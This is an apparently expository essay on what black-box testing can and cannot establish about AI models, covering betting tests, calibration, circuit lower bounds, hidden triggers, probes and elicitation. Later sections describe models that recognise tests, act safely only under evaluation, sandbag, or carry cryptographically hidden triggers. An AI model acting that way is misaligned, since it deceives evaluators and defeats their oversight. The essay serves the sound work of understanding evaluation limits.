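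If the developer's claim is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches c units is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). The evaluator can check the capital after every trial, stop at any time, and reject the claim once the capital reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim. Vovk suggests treating more than 10 units as strong evidence against the claim and more than 100 as decisive.

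The red team may use all earlier results to choose each task because the claim applies to every task. If the claim were instead that the average success rate is 80%, the red team could choose only tasks on which the model does badly, and the bettor would become rich even if the claim were true.

Betting also leads to a law of large numbers that holds on every sequence. Before each trial, a forecaster announces the expected result, a, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The bettor then chooses a stake A, which may be negative, and gains A times the difference between the result and a. By Shafer and Vovk's theorem, the bettor has a strategy that never goes into debt and guarantees that either the average difference between results and forecasts approaches zero or the bettor's capital grows without limit.

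The theorem holds for every sequence and assigns no probabilities to sequences. The sequences on which the forecasts fail to average out are those on which the bettor becomes infinitely rich. This meets Kelly's demand for success on every sequence, but with a weaker conclusion than he wanted, because the theorem doesn't determine which outcome will occur.

A version for a fixed number of trials N has a short proof. Let S be the sum of the differences so far, where each difference is the result minus the forecast, and let Q be the sum of their squares. If the bettor stakes 2S/N on the next trial, the capital after each trial is 1 + (S² − Q)/N. Each squared difference is at most 1, so Q is at most N and the capital never falls below S²/N. If the forecasts average 80% over 1,000 trials and the model passes 70%, then S is −100 and the bettor finishes with at least 10 units.

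This bettor is cautious because its strategy must work against any forecasts. If every forecast is 80%, the bettor who multiplies their money by 1.5 after each failure and by 0.875 after each pass turns one unit into more than a trillion over 1,000 trials with 700 passes.

### Which claims a betting test can establish

Bets can also establish a claim by providing evidence against every alternative. A good test would rarely accept a false claim, even if testing never stopped, and would almost surely accept a true one eventually. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, determined exactly when such a test exists for independent draws from a fixed distribution.

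The condition requires a finite or infinite list of events, each concerning a fixed, finite number of draws. For every distribution on which the claim is true, some event on the list must be more probable under that distribution than under any distribution on which the claim is false.

| Claim to establish | Alternative | Events that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate is above 80% | it is at most 80% | one draw passes |
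| The success rate is not exactly 80% | it is exactly 80% | one draw passes, or one draw fails |
| The model's answers to a prompt vary | it always gives the same answer | two answers differ |
| The success rate is exactly 80% | it is any other rate | none |

The third row shows why a single draw may not be enough. Any one answer could come from a model that always gives that answer, so it takes two different answers to rule such a model out. The last row matches Genin and Kelly's finding that a claim about an exact rate can only be refuted.

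To build the test, Ramdas turns each event into a bet that pays when the event occurs. The bettor doesn't know which event to bet on, so they divide the starting capital among all the events and many stake sizes. If the claim is true, at least one of these bets grows exponentially in the long run and outweighs all the losses. For any particular distribution on which the claim is true, the expected number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false declaration.

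The theorem doesn't apply when an opponent chooses the tasks, because they are then no longer drawn from one unchanging distribution. The developer's claim about every task can still be tested on tasks chosen this way, because the claim determines fair odds for each trial separately.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can survive a test without knowing anything about the model. For example, a forecaster could announce 100% after every pass and 0% after every failure. Each later forecast is then just the previous result, so when the differences between results and forecasts are added up, everything cancels except the last result and the first forecast. Their average after n trials is therefore at most 1/n in size on every sequence, even one an opponent has arranged.

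Calibration is a more demanding test. It requires that the model pass about 70% of the trials with a forecast of 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. The forecaster who always predicts the last result fails this test badly if passes and failures alternate, because every forecast is then wrong.

An opponent can defeat any forecaster who follows a fixed rule. The opponent arranges a failure whenever the rule puts the chance of a pass at 50% or more, and a pass otherwise. All the trials with high forecasts then fail, and all those with low forecasts pass.

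Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts at random. The opponent may know the probability of each forecast being chosen, but must choose the next result before seeing the forecast. The forecaster can then, with high probability, come as close to perfect calibration as they like in the long run. This holds for every sequence of results, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how the results arise.

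One proof treats calibration as a game between a forecaster and an opponent, with a fixed number of trials and a finite set of possible forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including the probabilities of any random choices, they could calculate the probability that the next trial will pass and announce the nearest available forecast, which would make them well calibrated with high probability. The minimax theorem implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every random plan, they also have a single random plan that works against all of them, which they can follow without knowing anything about the opponent.

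Well-calibrated forecasts of a model's test results therefore don't show that the developer who made them understands the model. Comparing the developer's forecasts with a second forecaster's is more informative. Vovk gives a result he calls Jeffreys's law, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. If two forecasters keep announcing clearly different probabilities, a bettor who plays against each of them separately is certain to become rich against at least one.

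For example, suppose one forecaster announces 80% for each of 100 trials and the other announces 50%. Whatever the results, the bettor can ensure that the capital from betting against at least one of them reaches about 194 units. If the first forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the capital from betting against them ever reaches 194 units is at most 1 in 194, so the bettor will almost certainly discredit the second forecaster.

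## What finite black-box testing cannot certify

Weighted samples can estimate a model's average success rate, and betting tests can discredit a claim about every task. Some evaluators also want a certificate that a model follows a rule on every input, or on all but a few. Without assumptions about the model, no finite set of test results can provide this certificate, because another model could give the same answers on the tested inputs and different answers everywhere else. Wu and colleagues proved that this problem remains even when the model's size is limited.

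### A simple model with a hidden fault

Their theorem is about Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that turn a string of n bits into a single output bit. An output of 1 means the tested model fails on that input, and 0 means it passes. The evaluator can't see the gates but may submit any input, choose each one based on earlier results, and make random choices. The goal is to estimate the total number of failures to within M.

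If the evaluator may submit T inputs, and T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, then no method can reach the goal with probability at least 2/3 for every circuit up to a given size. The size limit only has to allow a circuit to compare its input with fixed numbers, which takes a number of gates proportional to n.

For the proof, number the inputs from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and write W for 2M + 1.

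1. Toss a fair coin to choose the model. On heads it is flawless, and on tails it fails on exactly W consecutive inputs, with a starting point drawn at random.
2. Take an evaluator who makes no random choices. The flawless model passes every test, so the evaluator's rule leads to one fixed list of at most T inputs. With the faulty model, the evaluator follows the same list for as long as the tests miss the interval, since the results so far are the same.
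3. The interval has 2ⁿ − W + 1 possible starting points, and each input lies in at most W of the possible intervals. The chance that the list hits the interval is therefore at most TW/(2ⁿ − W + 1). Since TW and W are both at most a quarter of 2ⁿ, this is below 1/3.
4. If the list misses the interval, the evaluator gives the same estimate for both models. The true numbers of failures are 0 and 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both. The evaluator is therefore wrong about at least one of the two models, which makes the overall chance of error more than 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3.
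5. An evaluator who makes random choices is in effect picking one such rule at random, so their average chance of error is also above 1/3. At least one particular model must then give them a chance of error that high.

The faulty model is barely more complicated than the flawless one, since it only adds a check for whether the input lies between two fixed numbers. Anyone who knew the design could describe the fault completely by giving its starting point, which takes n bits. But an evaluator who has to find the fault by testing may need far more than n tests, because each test that misses the fault rules out only a few possible starting points.

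### Forty-bit inputs

Suppose each input has 40 bits, about as much as five typed characters, and the evaluator will accept an error of 1,000 failures. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs, and W is 2,001. A quarter of 2⁴⁰ divided by 2,001 is about 137 million, so by the theorem, 137 million tests are not enough.

Testing all 1.1 trillion inputs would reveal the exact number of failures. This is consistent with the theorem, which only covers evaluators who run at most 137 million tests. Exhaustive testing takes about 8,000 times as many. The table shows what evaluators can achieve with more tests.

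| Tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 38 hours | too few for any method |
| 549 million, evenly spaced | 6 days | certain to hit any 2,001 consecutive failures |
| 1.65 billion, drawn at random | 19 days | 95% chance of hitting at least one of any 2,001 failures |
| 1.1 trillion | 35 years | exact number of failures |

Evenly spaced test inputs would hit the interval in the proof, but another model could have all its failures between those inputs. Random draws work wherever the failures are, provided the model was fixed before the draws. However, finding a failure shows only that the model isn't flawless. If the model fails on about half of all inputs, using Hoeffding's bound to estimate the number of failures to within 1,000 would take more draws than there are inputs.

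Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A prompt of 100 typed characters has about 800 bits, and 10²³⁶ tests would be too few for the same tolerance. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the transformers that language models are based on, but their proof covers only circuits.

### Why parity functions are easy to test

A parity function uses some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If it uses the first and third bits, for example, it returns 1 for the input 100 and 0 for 101.

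Suppose the evaluator knows that the model's failures follow some parity function. If the function uses no bits, the model never fails. If it uses at least one, the model fails on exactly half of all inputs. We can show this by choosing one of the bits that the function uses and pairing each input with the input that differs only in that bit. The model fails on exactly one input in each pair.

Wu and colleagues note that a few random tests are enough to distinguish a perfect model from a faulty one. A faulty model passes 20 random tests in a row only about once in a million times. The evaluator can even identify the function with certainty by testing the 40 inputs that contain a single 1, because the model fails on each of these if and only if the function uses the bit set to 1.

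Both kinds of fault need only small circuits, so the size of the model doesn't explain why 40 tests are enough for parity faults while 137 million are too few for hidden intervals. Parity faults are easier to catch because no parity function fails on just a few inputs. But the evaluator must know in advance that any failures follow a parity function, because a model with a hidden interval would also pass all 40 tests if none of the inputs fell in that interval.

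Agarwal (2026) also argues, in *No Certificate for Alignment*, that no procedure based on finite testing can finish in a reasonable time, never certify a bad system, and never reject a good one. The argument assumes that for any finite set of tests, some good system and some bad system give the same answers. A procedure that sees only those answers must treat the two systems alike, so it either certifies the bad one or rejects the good one.

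Nearly everything depends on that assumption, and a well-chosen test can greatly weaken it. In Agarwal's main example, each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above the system's threshold. A system is good if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on numbers between the two, so tests elsewhere can't distinguish them. But an evaluator who knows how these systems work can test 0.05. An output of 1 means the threshold is below 0.05, so the system is good. An output of 0 means the threshold is 0.05 or higher, so the system is bad unless its threshold is exactly 0.05.

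### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

The hidden interval makes up a tiny share of all inputs, so it may never matter to users. A fault is more worrying if it depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls such a condition a trigger. Triggers can arise by accident. For example, a company may test a self-driving car mostly on dry roads and then sell it to someone who lives where it often snows.

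Srivastava's main result for random testing makes these assumptions:

- The trigger occurs in at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a larger share δ of inputs in use.
- Without the trigger, the model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe model.
- The evaluator sees only outputs and has no inputs from real use.

The harm from each output is a number between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average harm with the trigger and without it. The evaluator draws m test inputs at random and estimates the model's average harm in use. Srivastava proved that the expected error of this estimate is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe.

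Suppose the trigger occurs in one test input in 100,000 but in 20% of real requests. The model does the greatest possible harm whenever the trigger occurs and none otherwise, so L is 1. Its average harm in use is 20%, compared with zero for the safe model. There is about a 90% chance that the trigger never occurs in 10,000 random tests, in which case the evaluator cannot tell the models apart. An estimate of 10% would be wrong by 10 points for both models.

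Srivastava's bound gives an expected error of at least 4.5 points here. A direct calculation for these two models raises this to about 9 points, so the bound is somewhat loose. More testing reduces the problem. About 300,000 random tests give the evaluator a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, but someone who doesn't know ε can't tell whether that many is enough.

If the evaluator knew which test inputs contained the trigger, giving those rare inputs more weight would correct the average. But the chi-squared divergence between test inputs and real requests is at least about 4,000 in this example, so the evaluator would need thousands of times as many draws to match the accuracy of a sample of real requests.

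### Searching for the trigger

Srivastava constructs a case in which searching actively does not help an evaluator find the trigger sooner. A hash function assigns each possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the trigger is present if the number is below ε. The hash function is chosen so that its values on any m different inputs are independent, so earlier results offer no clue about where to look next. However the evaluator chooses m inputs, the chance of finding the trigger is at most mε.

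For this case Srivastava states a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε) on the expected error. This is far weaker than the bound for random tests because it contains ε in place of δ. With the numbers from the example, the expected error after 10,000 adaptive tests is at least 0.0002 percentage points, which hardly matters. The bound is small because a trigger scattered in this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The bound doesn't show that a common danger can escape an adaptive search.

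Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that the evaluator cannot feasibly produce. Each input contains a puzzle and a proposed solution, and the trigger is present if the solution is correct. Only someone with a secret key can solve the puzzles in a reasonable time. If all real inputs come from someone with the key, every real input contains the trigger. A random test input with a 128-bit puzzle contains it with a probability below one in 10³⁸.

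This result assumes that suitable puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute which puzzle a given solution belongs to, since they could otherwise choose a solution first and then compute its puzzle. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator has no inputs from real use, because even one would contain a working trigger.

### Tests that a model can recognise

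The trigger can also be any sign that nobody is testing the model. Srivastava cites research suggesting that models can tell evaluation from real use. Such a model could behave safely only during tests. It could also deliberately fail tests to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

A trigger that is more common in real use than in tests helps tell the two apart. The total variation distance d measures how much they differ, as the largest difference between the probability of a set of inputs in testing and in use. The inputs that contain the trigger are one such set, so the trigger's probability can be at most d higher in use than in tests.

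An ideal judge who sees an even mix of test inputs and real ones can classify a fraction (1 + d)/2 of them correctly, where d is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. If the trigger occurs in almost no tests and 20% of real requests, the judge gets at least 60% right. A model therefore doesn't have to recognise tests very reliably to behave quite differently in use. If an ideal judge could get only 52% right, d would be 4%, and the average harm in use could differ from the average in tests by at most 4 points.

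Making tests look like real use can therefore narrow the gap, but it is harder to measure by how much. Evaluators can ask particular judges, including the model itself, to tell test inputs from real ones. A judge that succeeds shows that the two kinds of input are distinguishable, but they may still be distinguishable if it fails, because another judge might notice something it overlooked. A model that recognises tests may also answer wrongly when asked whether an input is a test.

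### When even a complete record is not enough

On a complete stream, an evaluator would eventually test an input in the hidden interval. They would also keep encountering a trigger that is rare in tests but continues to occur. If the trigger never occurs in tests, even an endless record cannot show how the model responds to it.

Kelly uses the term "global underdetermination" for cases where two possible worlds produce exactly the same endless data, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. Any method gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so it fails to converge to the truth in at least one. In Lin's hard raven problem, the demon who hides a white raven forever creates such a case.

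Assigning probabilities doesn't solve this problem because, as Lin points out, more data never change the ratio between the probabilities of two such worlds. Suppose an evaluator is initially 90% confident that a model never fails, and gives a 9% chance to failures that will eventually show up in tests and a 1% chance to failures that occur only in use. As the passes accumulate, the 9% shrinks towards zero, but the ratio between the other two possibilities stays at 90 to 1. The evaluator's confidence that the model never fails therefore rises towards a limit of 98.9%. An evaluator who started with equal probabilities for those two possibilities would end up at 50%.

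A test stream can permanently omit some tasks even if it contains every possible prompt. The same prompt may reach the model on a different date, with different tools, or through a customer's account instead of a testing program. If the model's behaviour depends on such details, each combination of prompt and circumstances is a separate task, and a stream presented only under test conditions omits the combinations that occur only outside testing.

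An evaluator could avoid the difficulty by making claims only about how a model behaves under test conditions. Lin discusses a similar proposal, that scientists should care only about the ravens they will observe, and replies that this restriction needs to be justified. It would be hard to justify in capability evaluation, because developers and regulators run tests mainly to find out how a model will behave outside them.

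### What a success and a failure prove

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) distinguishes obligations, which require a system to show some behaviour, from prohibitions, which forbid it. Tests can verify an obligation and refute a prohibition, but even infinitely many tests can't refute an obligation or verify a prohibition.

Torabi Dashti and Basin allow a system to give different outputs for the same input, with no assumption about how often each one appears. However many times a tester has tried an input, the system might still be able to do something else with it. Testing can therefore reveal a behaviour the system has, but it cannot establish that the system lacks one, even if the tester could try every input.

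A single success shows that a model can break into a hardened network, and a model that recognises tests can't undo that evidence by failing later. If the model has only ever failed, it may lack the ability or be failing on purpose, and the record can look the same either way.

Success on a test is limited evidence of a wider ability, since the model may have memorised or guessed the answers. Many language models also choose their words at random and give every possible word at least a tiny probability. Such a model has some chance of producing any answer, so it is trivially true that it can succeed. A useful claim says how often it succeeds.

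To infer inability from failure, a tester must assume something that the tests alone can't establish. One sufficient assumption is that the system always produces an output and gives the same output for the same input. A wrong output then rules out the right one for that input. Torabi Dashti and Basin illustrate this with a coffee machine and a slot machine. If a coffee machine takes a coin and gives no coffee, people reasonably conclude that it is broken, because they expect it to do the same thing every time. They don't expect that of a slot machine, so they don't conclude from one losing spin that it can't pay out.

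A weaker assumption is that the system chooses randomly and fairly, so that enough repetitions of an input will reveal everything it can do with that input. Statistical tests for the absence of a capability rely on similar reasoning. But if the model fails because it detects the test, even 299 failures in a row support a success rate below 1% only for occasions when it classifies the situation as a test.

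### Are trained models like the ones in the proofs?

The proofs concern the worst model that fits the test results, while real models come from training. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. A defender of testing can reasonably add that training is unlikely to produce a model that fails on exactly 2,001 consecutive numbers and nowhere else.

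This reply depends on knowing how often training produces hidden faults. Passing more tests can't establish that, because these are the faults the tests would miss. Developers could count how many earlier models developed serious faults in use that testing had not revealed. If 2 out of 200 had done so, they might give a new model a 1% chance of having one. They would then have to assume that the new model resembles the earlier ones, that the earlier models' faults have been found, and that nobody has deliberately planted a trigger. A change in training methods could undermine the first assumption, and a model that became better at recognising tests could undermine the second.

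Testers can also limit hidden faults by assuming that the model treats similar inputs alike. Torabi Dashti and Basin mention such uniformity assumptions, which let a tester draw a conclusion about a whole group of inputs from a few of them. For example, when two ten-digit numbers are added by hand, each of the ten positions either produces a carry or doesn't, which gives 1,024 possible patterns. If a model's success depended only on this pattern, 1,024 tests, one for each pattern, would cover about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of numbers. But a model that had learned one particular sum wrongly would break the assumption. Tests can expose such an exception if they happen to include it, but they can't show that there are none.

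Methods for finding planted triggers also rely on structure. According to Srivastava, some assume that inputs with the trigger form a cluster in the model's internal activity, and others assume that small changes to an input affect whether the trigger works. These methods may well find triggers with these patterns, but a trigger scattered by a hash function has neither pattern. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out only the kinds of trigger the method was designed to detect.

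### Looking inside the model

Black-box limits don't apply to an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals. Such an evaluator could use a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Srivastava measures a probe's quality, γ, by adding the share of triggered inputs it flags to the share of ordinary inputs it leaves unflagged, then subtracting 1. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and one that guesses at random has a γ of 0.

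Suppose a probe is right about 90% of triggered inputs and 90% of ordinary ones, so γ is 0.8, and it flags 26% of real requests. To correct for the probe's errors, the evaluator subtracts the 10% it would flag if no requests contained the trigger, then divides the remaining 16 points by 0.8. This gives an estimate that 20% of requests contain the trigger. On test inputs, where the trigger almost never occurs, the same probe would flag only about 10%. By Hoeffding's bound, about 1,150 random requests are enough to estimate how common the trigger is in use to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

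Estimating the average harm takes more data. Srivastava states that 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) inputs from real use and the same number from testing are enough to keep the error within r with probability 1 − η. With this probe, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 61,700 of each. For a probe that is right only 60% of the time on both kinds of input, the number is 16 times as large.

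The true requirement may be much larger than this figure, because the calculation uses all the test inputs to estimate how harmful the model is with the trigger, although hardly any of them contain it. The evaluator also needs inputs from real use. If they can grade the model's answers to those inputs, they don't need a probe to estimate the average harm, because 738 random requests would give the same margin and confidence. A probe is more useful when real answers are hard to grade, or as a warning that real requests affect the model differently from tests. In either case, the evaluator must know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires some examples of the trigger.

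Formal verification uses the model's internal structure to prove a statement about every input in a given range. Agarwal describes two kinds of tool for neural networks. Exact solvers correctly decide whether a network satisfies certain precisely stated properties, but their running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Faster tools bound the network's outputs over a restricted range of inputs. They never certify a network that violates the property in that range, but they may fail to certify one that satisfies it.

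A mathematical proof that a model has some property over a chosen range of inputs covers the untested inputs in that range, which no black-box test can do without further assumptions. Someone has to state the property mathematically, which is fairly easy for a rule such as "the output never exceeds this limit" and much harder for "the model gives no dangerous help". The proof doesn't extend to inputs outside the range or to a different version of the model.

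### Drawing out hidden abilities

Evaluators can also try harder to make the model succeed (elicitation) by improving the prompt, providing better tools, allowing more attempts, or training the model briefly on examples of the task. Any success raises the proven level of ability. If a model scores 30% with a plain prompt and 70% with better tools, its ability with those tools is at least what the 70% score supports, and the lower score mainly shows that the plain prompt was a poor test.

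If every attempt to elicit an ability fails, the conclusion depends on how likely the methods were to reveal the ability if it existed. An evaluator can estimate this by trying them on models trained to hide an ability. Suppose the methods work on 90% of those models, and the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model under test is hiding the ability. If the methods fail to elicit it, this chance falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If they work on only half of the trained models, it falls to about 11%.

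This calculation assumes that an ability someone hid on purpose is about as easy to bring out as one that a model came to hide in ordinary training. Evaluators can't check this on the models that matter most, because nobody knows which of them are hiding anything. When evaluators use training to bring out an ability, a model that succeeds after seeing many examples may have learned the skill from them. Its success shows that the retrained model has the ability, but to conclude that the original model had it too, evaluators must assume that the examples were too few to teach it.
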